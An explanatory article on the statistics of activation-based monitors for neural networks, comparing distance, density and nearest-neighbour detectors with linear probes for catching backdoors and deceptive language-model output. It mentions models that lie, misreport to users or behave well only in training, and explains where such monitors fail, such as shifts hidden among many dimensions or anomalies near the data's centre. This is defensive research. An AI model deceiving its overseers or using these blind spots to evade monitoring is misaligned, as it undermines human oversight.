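# How high-dimensional geometry limits anomaly detection on model activations

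## What an activation detector does and how it is scored

Anomaly detection on model activations monitors a neural network through its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. An activation detector is a small program that reads these numbers and raises an alarm when they look different from normal activations or similar to something its makers want to catch. Researchers have used such detectors to find inputs unlike a network's training data, hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model, and statements that a language model makes despite representing them internally as false.

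*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using activation detectors on AI agents. A detector costs orders of magnitude less to run than a second language model that reads everything the first one does. Monitors that read text also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not be a faithful record of how it reached its decision. But activations are very long lists of numbers, and distances, densities and sample sizes behave differently in thousands of dimensions than in the two or three that shape most people's intuition. These differences explain much of what the detectors can and cannot do.

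### Activations and their dimension

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector of d numbers for each token, and each layer of the network takes that vector, adds another vector to it and passes the result on. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation, and d is its dimension. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives d = 2,304 for the 2B model, the smallest in the family, and 3,584 for the 9B model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and 16,384 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

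A prompt of 1,000 tokens that passes through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B therefore produces 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers. Detector builders pick one layer or a few, and then a rule for getting from many tokens to one verdict. The linear probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues read a single token near the end of the model's answer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) averages the activations over most of the answer. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores every token an agent writes and keeps the highest score, so a long run has more chances to set off the alarm than a short one. Whatever the rule, the detector has to turn a point x in a space of d dimensions into one number.

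### Distance, density and probes

The first way to do this is to measure how far x lies from the centre of the normal data. The builder collects a reference set, a sample of inputs that can be trusted to be normal, and computes two things from their activations: the mean μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, a d-by-d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation is then

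D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the space so that distance along each direction is measured in units of the data's spread in that direction. Suppose the normal data have two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other. A point 10 units from the mean has D = 1 if it lies along the wide axis, which is ordinary, but D = 10 if it lies along the narrow axis, which is very unusual. With d dimensions, the formula adds up the squared displacements along d independent directions, each measured in standard deviations. For a language model that sum has thousands of terms, so a single large term can be hidden by the ordinary variation in the others.

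Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought this distance to deep image classifiers in a class-wise version. They computed a separate mean μ_c for each class c the network knows (cats, trucks and so on) but one shared Σ for all, and took the distance to the nearest class:

D²(x) = min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

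They expected this to work because, if every class formed a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, the best classifier would have the same form as the last layer these networks already use. This suggested that the activations might form such clouds. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, separate two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share one covariance. Neither is guaranteed to hold for any particular network. Language models have no fixed list of classes, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, measure the distance from a single mean of all their trusted data.

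Under a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the log density at x is −½D²(x) plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so flagging large distances is equivalent to flagging low densities. Other density detectors don't assume a Gaussian. One option, which Johnston and colleagues tried, is a normalizing flow, a second neural network that transforms the activations into a simple known distribution, from which the density of any point can be calculated.

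The other common option looks only at neighbours. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, rescale every activation to length one, store those of the training images, and for a new image compute

r_k(x) = the distance from x to its k-th nearest stored neighbour,

with k = 50 when the stored set was the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A large r_k means the point is isolated. This is a rough density estimate too: the ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbour holds k of the n reference points, so the density inside it is about k/n divided by the ball's volume, and the volume grows with r_k. Johnston and colleagues also use a relative of this score, the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours'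 surroundings are.

A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier. The simplest kind is linear: it computes w·x + b from the activation vector x and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold T. The weights w define one direction in the space, and movement at right angles to it doesn't change the result. To find w and b, the builder needs labeled examples of both kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a logistic regression to them, which finds the values that bring 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+b)) as close as possible to 1 on the deceptive examples and to 0 on the honest ones.

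Natarajan and colleagues label their data with little effort. They take about 200 plain factual statements and present each one twice as Gemma 2 9B's own words, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Each statement is labelled by the instruction that precedes it. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe has to rely on the state the instruction puts the model in, rather than on whether the statement turns out to be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead assemble 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 different sources and settings, partly to provide enough data for probes much larger than a linear one.

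Mahalanobis and density detectors need only normal examples, and in principle they can catch anomalies nobody has imagined. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, but it can ignore nearly all of the space. However, it learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the concept its builder had in mind. Natarajan and colleagues describe earlier probes of this kind that fired on fiction and role-play.

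### What counts as an anomaly

Papers on these detectors have at least three different targets, and results on one do not carry over to the others without further argument.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the network's training data. A typical test feeds photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained only on images of animals and vehicles. We can't infer how the network will respond to an input just because it is out of distribution, though we might suspect that the answer will be unreliable.

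A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare codeword. The rest of the input can be entirely ordinary, but the trigger makes the model respond differently.

Deception is harder to define. Hollinsworth and colleagues limit it to knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false, even if they happen to be true. In their example, two models both deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is true for one and a lie for the other, but the transcripts have the same structure, so the text does little to show which model is lying. Zhang and colleagues instead count an agent's report to its user as deceptive if it is materially misleading given what the agent had seen and done by that point, whatever the agent believed or intended. A probe trained on one definition may not detect deception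 under the other.

Distance and density scores measure rarity relative to the reference set, not any of the three. A prompt in a language that the reference set lacks, or one much longer than anything in it, can land far from the mean even though nothing is wrong. Conversely, if a model flatters its users in a tenth of the reference conversations, flattery is part of the normal cloud, and distance from the cloud's centre won't reveal it. Treating unusual activations as harmful assumes that harmful cases are rare and that they lie elsewhere in the space.

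Paul Christiano tried to move the definition closer to what people care about in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), which set out an approach that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, was pursuing. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding out what a model has worked out but does not report. The running example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In all the trusted cases where the diamond appears to stay put, it does stay put. On some new input, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, which is that a thief will replace the diamond with a fake.

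The proposal is to explain, in terms of the network's weights, why it produces the outputs it does on trusted inputs, and then to test whether this explanation also accounts for its output on each new input. Let f(x) be a number that summarises the model's behaviour, with average E[f] on the trusted data. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] this explanation accounts for. This differs from looking for odd inputs because, as ARC points out in its post, a model may handle an outlier in the normal way and an innocuous input in an abnormal one. The hope is that the method could catch a model that behaved well in training only because this served some other goal, and that starts giving false answers once deployed. Backdoors are the clean test case because the experimenter knows which of two mechanisms produced each output.

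The weak point is the word "explanation". Christiano had no adequate definition of it and presented the post partly as a motivation for finding one. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, likewise writes that no accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism exists, and that finding one is arguably the largest part of the problem. Experiments do without. The experimenter takes a network, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted ones, and has to sort the untrusted ones into normal and anomalous without having seen any labels for them. (With labels this would be ordinary supervised learning, and one would train a probe.)

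In practice, the distance and density scores already described often do this sorting. Johnston and colleagues hypothesise that when a model works in an anomalous way, its internal behaviour is a statistical outlier. They tested detectors on models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. But a detector fitted on Alice prompts could do well just by responding to the new name. The researchers therefore used sixteen names of each kind, with different names for fitting and testing. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B then did the same or worse on every task except modular addition. Some of its earlier success had apparently come from detecting an unfamiliar name rather than an unfamiliar way of computing the answer.

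### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

A detector needs a threshold to turn scores into alarms. Detectors that need only normal data have a standard method for setting one, which *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies to the nearest-neighbour score. The method sorts the scores of the n reference points in ascending order and puts the threshold at position n(1 − α), where α is the tolerated share of false alarms. With 10,000 reference points and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 9,900th score, and 1% of the reference points lie above it. Whether 1% of future normal inputs will also lie above it depends on how well the reference set represents them.

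At a given threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of anomalous cases that it flags. This pair of rates is the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, and varying it produces a curve of operating points. The usual summary of this curve is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance performance, and 1 is perfect.

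In a hypothetical example, detector A scores 100 normal cases and 10 anomalous ones. Of the normal cases, 95 score below 5, four score 8, and one scores 10. Of the anomalies, two score 9 and eight score 7. A threshold of 8.5 flags one normal case and two anomalies, for a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 20%. A threshold of 6 flags five normal cases and all ten anomalies, which raises the rates to 5% and 100%. Pairing each anomaly with each normal case gives 1,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the anomaly scores higher. The two anomalies at 9 each outscore 99 normal cases and the eight at 7 each outscore 95, so the AUROC is (2 × 99 + 8 × 95) / 1,000 = 0.958.

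Detector B scores nine of the ten anomalies above every normal case but scores the tenth below 42 normal cases. That gives 900 + 58 = 958 wins, so its AUROC is the same.

| | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | at 5% | at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.958 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Detector B | 0.958 | 90% | 90% | 100% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, A misses 80% of anomalies and B misses 10%. AUROC does not distinguish them because it averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. False-positive rates below 1% get one hundredth of the total weight, so a detector could catch no anomalies in that range and still reach an AUROC of 0.99. But a runtime monitor has to work in that range, because normal cases vastly outnumber anomalous ones and even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

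A probe tested on real data performed much like detector A. Zhang and colleagues ran agents on everyday office and shopping tasks under pressure to misreport, then replayed the Gemini agents' transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations they could read. Their linear probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. There were only 37 deceptive runs, so the 18.9% represents seven runs and could easily have been much higher or lower. Zhang and colleagues also counted false positives per turn of the conversation but true positives per whole run. An honest run of many turns has many chances to be flagged, so the share of honest runs flagged at the "1%" setting is probably well above 1%.

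The older image benchmarks use the opposite scoring convention from work on activations. Lee and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positive class and foreign ones as the negative class, and they negate the distance so that a high score means "normal". Sun and colleagues, and Müller and Hein, follow the same convention. A "true positive" is then a normal image that the detector accepts, and a "false positive" is a foreign image that it accepts. The usual headline figure, "FPR at 95% TPR" or FPR95, is therefore the share of anomalies a monitor misses when its threshold flags 5% of normal inputs.

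On CIFAR-10, for example, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.15% for their nearest-neighbour detector on a conventionally trained network. For a monitor, which counts anomalies as positives, this is a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 70.85%. When Lee and colleagues report a "true negative rate" of 90.9%, they mean that the detector caught 90.9% of the foreign images, again with 5% of the normal ones flagged. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score cancel out. Sun and colleagues also report cutting the "false positive rate" by 24.77% against a strong Mahalanobis baseline on the large ImageNet dataset, which means that their detector caught more anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. That rate is fixed at 5%, five times the 1% rate at which the probe of Zhang and colleagues missed four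 out of five deceptive runs.

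## Why a distance over thousands of dimensions hides a shift in one

When activations have thousands of dimensions, as in current language models, ordinary variation in the squared Mahalanobis distance can hide an anomaly large enough for a probe along its direction to detect almost every time.

The calculation below assumes ideal conditions for the distance detector. Normal activations are exactly Gaussian, and the builder knows their true mean and covariance, so there is no error from estimating them on a limited sample.

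### Normal activations lie in a thin shell

Subtracting the mean and rescaling by the covariance turns each activation into d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance is then

D² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d².

The square of a standard normal variable z has mean 1 and variance E[z⁴] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2. The means and variances of independent terms add, so D², the sum of d such squares, has mean d and variance 2d. For Llama 3.1 8B, with d = 4,096, D² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8,192 ≈ 90.5.

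The distance D varies much less than D². D is close to √4,096 = 64, so a change of 90.5 in D² changes D by about 90.5 / (2 × 64) ≈ 0.7. This 0.7 is the same in any high dimension, because √(2d) and 2√d grow at the same rate. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian therefore lie in a shell around the mean. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) explains that this shell gets thinner relative to its radius as d grows. In 4,096 dimensions, nearly all normal activations have a D between 62 and 66.

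The thin shell is an example of concentration of measure. If a function f of a standard Gaussian vector never changes by more than the distance the vector moves, the probability that f differs from its average by t or more is at most 2e^(−t²/4) for any dimension d. Both D and the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour meet this condition. Ascarate and colleagues, who look for anomalies in the compressed codes of an autoencoder, stress that the anomaly score is itself a function of the vector, so its values bunch together too.

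How easily a score detects an anomaly depends on how far the anomaly moves the score compared with the score's ordinary spread. Bunching alone does not make anomalies hard to detect. The output of a linear probe whose weight vector has length one also meets the condition for bunching, and its standard deviation on normal data is 1, slightly more than the distance's 0.7.

### What a shift in one direction adds

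Suppose an anomaly moves the mean activation by Δ standard deviations in one direction and changes nothing else. After rescaling, the Gaussian cloud looks the same from every side, so we can rotate the axes until the shift lies along the first one. The first coordinate becomes z + Δ, and its square is

(z + Δ)² = z² + 2Δz + Δ².

This has mean 1 + Δ². Its variance is 2 + 4Δ², because z² contributes 2, 2Δz contributes 4Δ², and the two are uncorrelated. The other d − 1 coordinates are unchanged, so for an anomaly D² has mean d + Δ² and variance 2d + 4Δ².

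On average, the anomaly raises D² by Δ², but D² already varies among ordinary inputs with a standard deviation of about √(2d). With Δ = 5 and d = 4,096, the increase is 25 and the standard deviation is 90.5. D itself is about 64 for an ordinary input, and by Pythagoras' theorem a shift of 5 at right angles raises it to √(4,096 + 25) ≈ 64.2. The distance grows by only 0.2, whereas the output of a probe along the shift grows by 5.

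Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023) prove this in *No Free Lunch*. Their detector flags any point whose likelihood under the normal Gaussian is below a threshold, which here is the same as flagging large values of D². If the false-positive rate and Δ stay fixed as d grows, the detector gets closer to flagging inputs at random, because its true-positive rate converges to its false-positive rate. The gap between the two rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

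The proof first writes the threshold as d + y√(2d). By the central limit theorem, D² on normal data approaches a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so the false-positive rate approaches the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds y. A rate of 1% corresponds to y = 2.326 in every dimension. For anomalies the curve has nearly the same width but sits Δ² further to the right. The share of anomalies above the threshold is therefore the false-positive rate plus the area of a strip of width Δ² just below the threshold, under the curve for normal data. The height of the curve there is about e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd), which gives

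true-positive rate ≈ false-positive rate + Δ² e^(−y²/2) / √(4πd).

As d grows, the strip keeps its width but the curve gets wider and lower, so the area falls as 1/√d, and quadrupling the dimension halves the gap.

Reiss and colleagues misprint the mean of D² for anomalies as 2d + Δ² in both the main text's proof sketch and the appendix. The correct value is d + Δ². They use it in the integral that follows, so the theorem stands. If the misprinted mean were right, detection would instead get easier with every added dimension. At d = 4,096, the anomalies would be about 45 standard deviations above the normal data.

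### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

With d = 4,096, Δ = 5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold on D² is 4,096 + 2.326 × 90.5 ≈ 4,307. For anomalies, D² has a mean of 4,121 and a standard deviation of √(8,192 + 100) ≈ 91.1. The threshold is about 2.04 standard deviations above that mean, so only about 2% of anomalies exceed it. (The theorem's formula gives 1.7% because it keeps only the leading term.) An alarm is only about twice as likely on an anomaly as on a normal input, and the AUROC is about 0.58.

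A probe along the direction of the shift has a threshold of 2.326 at the same false-positive rate. Its output on anomalies averages 5, so it catches 99.6% of them.

The table repeats the calculation for other dimensions. It uses the exact distributions of D², which matters at d = 64, where the distribution is still noticeably skewed.

| Detector | Share caught at 1% false positives, Δ = 5 | AUROC, Δ = 5 | Δ needed to catch 90% |
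|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, d = 1 | 99.2% | above 0.999 | 3.9 |
| Distance, d = 64 | 37% | 0.91 | 7.2 |
| Distance, d = 4,096 | 2.0% | 0.58 | 18 |
| Distance, d = 16,384 | 1.4% | 0.54 | 26 |
| Probe along the shift, any d | 99.6% | above 0.999 | 3.6 |

At d = 64 the distance is a mediocre detector. Most of the decline in detection happens between 64 dimensions and the few thousand of a small language model. Increasing the dimension further, to the 16,384 of the largest Llama 3.1 model, makes little difference at Δ = 5 because the distance is already little better than chance.

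The probe in this comparison has a perfect direction, which no real probe has. If its direction makes an angle θ with the ideal one, the anomaly moves its output by Δ cos θ instead of Δ. At 60 degrees off, the shift of 5 becomes 2.5, and the probe still catches 57% of anomalies. It does as badly as the distance in 4,096 dimensions only when it is about 87 degrees off. A direction picked at random is usually even further off. Its cosine with the shift is typically about 1/64, and such a probe would catch roughly 1.2% of anomalies. A probe can therefore be useful with only a rough idea of the direction, though one trained on the wrong concept may be useless. The distance detector doesn't need a direction, but it detects a shift of a given size equally poorly in every direction.

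### How much knowledge of the direction is worth

D² is weak at detecting a shift in a completely unknown direction because the problem itself is hard, and no other score has better worst-case power. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the classical tests for whether a Gaussian vector has a nonzero mean. If we know only that the shift has at least a certain total size, the test based on the sum of squares has the best worst-case power of any test. As d grows, this test becomes powerless if Δ²/√d tends to zero and fully reliable if Δ²/√d tends to infinity. The shift therefore has to grow as d^(1/4) to stay detectable.

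Any restriction on the possible directions makes the problem easier. Suppose the shift lies along one of the d coordinate axes, but we don't know which. The natural test uses the largest coordinate in absolute value. Among d standard normal values, the largest is usually around √(2 ln d), so a shift somewhat bigger than that will stand out. The sum of squares still needs a shift of about d^(1/4). Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that this is much larger when d is large, because the logarithm grows far more slowly than any power of d.

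With d = 4,096, √(2 ln d) is about 4.1. Keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold of about 4.7 on the largest coordinate. A coordinate shifted by Δ = 5 exceeds that threshold 61% of the time, while the distance detector catches 2% of the same anomalies.

The candidate directions can be any directions, not only coordinate axes, and there can be more of them than dimensions. Arias-Castro and colleagues discuss signal-processing problems of this kind, where an engineer compares a measurement with a large "dictionary" of possible waveforms. With a million candidate directions, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate rises only to about 5.7. A shift of 7 along any one of them would then be detected 90% of the time.

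| What the builder knows about the shift | Test | How the required Δ grows | Δ for 90% caught at 1% false positives, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its direction | Linear probe | Constant | 3.6 |
| It lies along one of the d axes | Largest coordinate | √(2 ln d) | 6.0 |
| It lies along one of a million listed directions | Largest of a million projections | √(2 ln 1,000,000) | 7.0 |
| Nothing | Squared distance | d^(1/4) | 18 |

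*Sparse Signal Detection in Heteroscedastic Gaussian Sequence Models* (Chhor, Mukherjee and Sen, 2022) gives the detection limits at finite d for shifts that affect a small minority of coordinates. If the anomaly moves at most s coordinates, the smallest detectable Δ is of order √(s ln(1 + d/s²)) when s is below √d. Above √d, it is of order d^(1/4), and knowing that the shift is sparse no longer helps. For d = 4,096, this change occurs at around 64 coordinates, or 1.6% of the total.

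Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, analyse a test designed for this middle range. It develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level, until a senior researcher remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison for the d coordinates of one vector, at many significance levels α. At each level it computes

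HC(α) = √d × (fraction of coordinates significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

and the score is the largest of these values. Several dozen moderately large coordinates can raise it even if none of them is remarkable alone.

Suppose the anomaly shifts d^(1−β) coordinates by the same amount, with β between ½ and 1. For d = 4,096, this means between 1 and 64 coordinates. Donoho and Jin prove that as d grows, higher criticism succeeds essentially wherever any test could. The largest-coordinate test matches it only when the shift affects at most about d^(1/4) coordinates, or 8 here. They also show that Fisher's method fails throughout the range if each shift is no larger than √(2 ln d). Fisher's method adds up the evidence from all coordinates by summing −2 ln p over their p-values, much as D² sums the squared coordinates.

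These theorems describe very large d, and higher criticism (HC) may not gain much at the size of a language model's activations. One of Donoho and Jin's calculations uses a million coordinates, of which 1,000 shift by 1.66 standard deviations. At the most informative level, HC has an expected value of 2.76, while the largest value on data with no shift is typically around 2.29. That margin is small, even though the vector is more than 200 times as long as that of Llama 3.1 8B. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), maps how rare and how weak the shifts can be, including a region where no method can detect them.

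A probe still catches many more anomalies than tests that search for the shift, as a smaller example shows. Suppose an anomaly in 4,096 dimensions moves 16 coordinates by 2.5 standard deviations each, for a total Δ of 10. At a 1% false positive rate, a test on the squared distance catches about 11% of such anomalies, and a test on the largest coordinate catches about 20%. A probe along the combined direction of the shift catches practically all of them.

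Unlike D², the sparse tests also depend on the choice of axes. An anomaly with Δ = 5 could instead move all 4,096 coordinates by 5/64 ≈ 0.08 standard deviations each. Neither the largest coordinate nor higher criticism would detect it, though a probe in that diagonal direction would still catch 99.6% of such anomalies. The builder needs knowledge of the network to justify assuming that a backdoor or a deceptive intention shifts activations along a few axes that can be listed in advance, because the mathematics does not guarantee it.

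### When extra dimensions help

The theorem of Reiss and colleagues keeps Δ fixed while d grows, so every added dimension contributes noise but no signal about the anomaly. They call the setup a toy model, and in real data, the added dimensions may well carry some signal.

In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) tested a shift that appears in every dimension. They drew 100,000 points from a standard Gaussian and placed one outlier at 2 standard deviations in each dimension. In one dimension the outlier doesn't stand out, because almost 5% of normal points lie at least as far from the centre. In 100 dimensions its distance from the centre is 20, while the normal points are at about 10, give or take 0.7. The normal distances are just as concentrated as before, but the outlier is now far from them. Zimek and colleagues conclude that concentration "per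 se is not the main problem".

They then fixed the dimension at 100 and varied how many of the dimensions were relevant. The outlier was 2 standard deviations from the mean in the relevant dimensions and took ordinary random values in the rest. They found that irrelevant dimensions can mask an outlier. With k relevant dimensions, the outlier's squared distance D² averages 100 + 3k, because each relevant dimension contributes 4 where a normal one would contribute 1. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate in 100 dimensions is about 136, so the average outlier crosses it once 12 of the 100 dimensions are relevant. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (2012), the same three researchers object to the common practice of grouping concentration and irrelevant attributes together as the "curse of dimensionality".

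Both effects appear in a small medical dataset that Reiss and colleagues use as an example. It records eight attributes of each patient, such as age and glucose level, and a nearest-neighbour detector fitted only on healthy people has to identify the patients with diabetes. Reiss and colleagues added the attributes one at a time, starting with the most relevant. Performance rose up to four attributes, then fell with each further one, and was lowest with all eight. Their experiments on images also suggest that a nearest-neighbour detector can fail even when a rich representation contains the relevant information.

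Distance-based detection on activations therefore depends on Δ²/√(2d), the increase in D² divided by its standard deviation on ordinary inputs. A wider network improves detection only if the anomaly also shifts the added dimensions enough for Δ² to grow faster than √d. An unfamiliar kind of input might cause such a shift, because it could change many features at once. A trigger that switches on one behaviour in an otherwise ordinary prompt could have a much narrower effect.

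### Narrow directions and effective dimension

Mahalanobis distance is good at finding anomalies that break a pattern normal activations follow closely, because it divides the shift in each direction by the standard deviation of normal activations in that direction. Suppose an anomaly moves the activation by 2.5 units in a direction where that standard deviation is 0.1. Then Δ, which is measured in standard deviations, is 25. This adds 625 to D², almost seven times the standard deviation of D² in 4,096 dimensions, and the detector catches more than 99.9% of these anomalies at 1% false positives. An ordinary distance without rescaling might not detect them at all.

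The spread of activations also raises a possible objection to the whole argument. If normal activations vary mostly along a few directions, perhaps their dimension is really much smaller than 4,096 and the theorem hardly applies. There is a standard way to express this. If the variances along the independent directions are σ₁², …, σ_d², one can define an effective dimension

d_eff = (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)² / (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴),

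which equals d when all variances are equal and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. Chhor and colleagues find that this quantity takes the place of d in setting how sparse a shift must be for sparsity to help. They also find that without any knowledge of the direction, a shift in raw units is detectable once its squared length is of order √(σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴). Directions with little variance contribute almost nothing to that sum.

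This helps a detector that uses the raw distance from the mean, but not one that uses Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance divides each direction by its standard deviation, so every direction has variance 1. A direction that accounts for a millionth of the raw variance then adds as much noise to D² as the direction with the largest variance, and D² again has mean d and variance 2d.

In an artificial case with 10 wide directions (standard deviation 10 each) and 4,086 narrow ones (standard deviation 0.1 each), the effective dimension is about 11. The table shows the share of anomalies caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

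| Anomaly | Δ | Raw distance | Mahalanobis distance | Probe along the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units in a wide direction | 5 | 86% | 2% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 units in a narrow direction | 5 | 1% | 2% | 99.6% |
| 2.5 units in a narrow direction | 25 | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Neither distance is better in general, so choosing between them means guessing where anomalies will lie. Raw distance works well for anomalies in the wide directions but misses those in other directions. Mahalanobis distance can detect an anomaly in any direction, but only if Δ is large.

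Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found a real network that resembles the first row. They split an image classifier's Mahalanobis distance by direction and compared images of the kinds it was trained on with images of other everyday objects and animals. The unfamiliar images had clearly larger distances along the 120 directions with the most variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, which made up so much of the total that they hid the difference. The total distance had an AUROC of 0.75. To test this explanation, Ren and colleagues simulated Gaussian classes with the anomaly shifted in only one dimension. The distance again performed poorly for such a simple problem, with an AUROC of 0.83.

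To fix this, they subtract a second Mahalanobis distance, measured to a single Gaussian fitted on all classes together. Directions in which the classes don't differ contribute about the same to both distances, so their contributions cancel out. This raised the AUROC to 0.81 on the images and to 1.00 in the simulation. But the method needs labelled classes. A language-model detector like that of Johnston and colleagues measures distance from one overall mean, so the two distances would be identical and their difference always zero.

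Someone building a detector without class labels could keep only the directions in which activations vary most. In the Gaussian model, at a 1% false positive rate, a distance over 120 directions catches 22% of anomalies with Δ = 5 if the shift lies within those directions, compared with 2% for a distance over all 4,096. If the shift lies outside the 120, the detector catches 1%, the same as chance.

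Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, which can make a shift easier or harder to detect. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that classes of real images, measured in pixels, occupy much smaller regions than theories based on concentration usually assume. This could leave more empty space where an anomaly would be visible. But Müller and Hein found that the lengths of activation vectors vary strongly in some image classifiers, and they link this to the uneven performance of Mahalanobis detectors across models. If D varied by 5% between normal inputs, its standard deviation at d = 4,096 would be 3.2 instead of the Gaussian model's 0.7, making the extra 0.2 from a shift of Δ = 5 even harder to see.

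## Why high likelihood and near neighbours are weak signs of normality

In thousands of dimensions, an anomaly can have a higher likelihood and nearer neighbours than any normal input just by lying closer to the middle of the data than any normal input does.

### The most likely point is not a typical one

A Gaussian's log density is −½D² plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The density is therefore highest at the mean, far inside the thin shell that holds nearly all normal activations. In 4,096 dimensions, this shell is at about D = 64. An anomaly halfway between the mean and the shell, at D = 32, has a log density ½(4,096 − 1,024) = 1,536 higher than an ordinary point, so its density is e^1,536 times as high.

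Normal points almost never occur near the centre, where density is highest, because that region has so little volume. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so in 4,096 dimensions, halving the radius divides the volume by 2^4,096, or about e^2,839. Probability is density times volume, and the loss of volume far outweighs the gain in density.

Anomalies that vary slightly less than normal data also end up too close to the mean. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, D² averages about 3,318, more than eight standard deviations below its normal average. A detector that flags only large distances then has an AUROC of practically zero. In 10 dimensions, its AUROC on the same anomalies would be 0.37.

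*Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for detectors that train a network to pull normal data into a ball and flag whatever falls outside. A point with all its features near zero is unlike any of the training data, but it passes as normal. The paper shows this in a dataset of graphs, where anomalies landed near the centre. Its solution is to accept only points between two concentric spheres.

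### Foreign images with higher likelihood

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10. They then measured the likelihood it gave to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Since each image has 3,072 dimensions, this gap of 1.075 means that Glow gave the house numbers a density about 2^3,300 times as high.

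Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained flows didn't help. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

To explain this, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log likelihood around the mean image. If both datasets have the same mean, then

average log p(foreign) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ tr[H (Σ_foreign − Σ_training)],

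where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean. Near a peak, log p curves downward in every direction, so a dataset with less variance gets a higher likelihood. The house numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three colour channels. They therefore "sit inside" CIFAR-10, much like the Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.9. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood.

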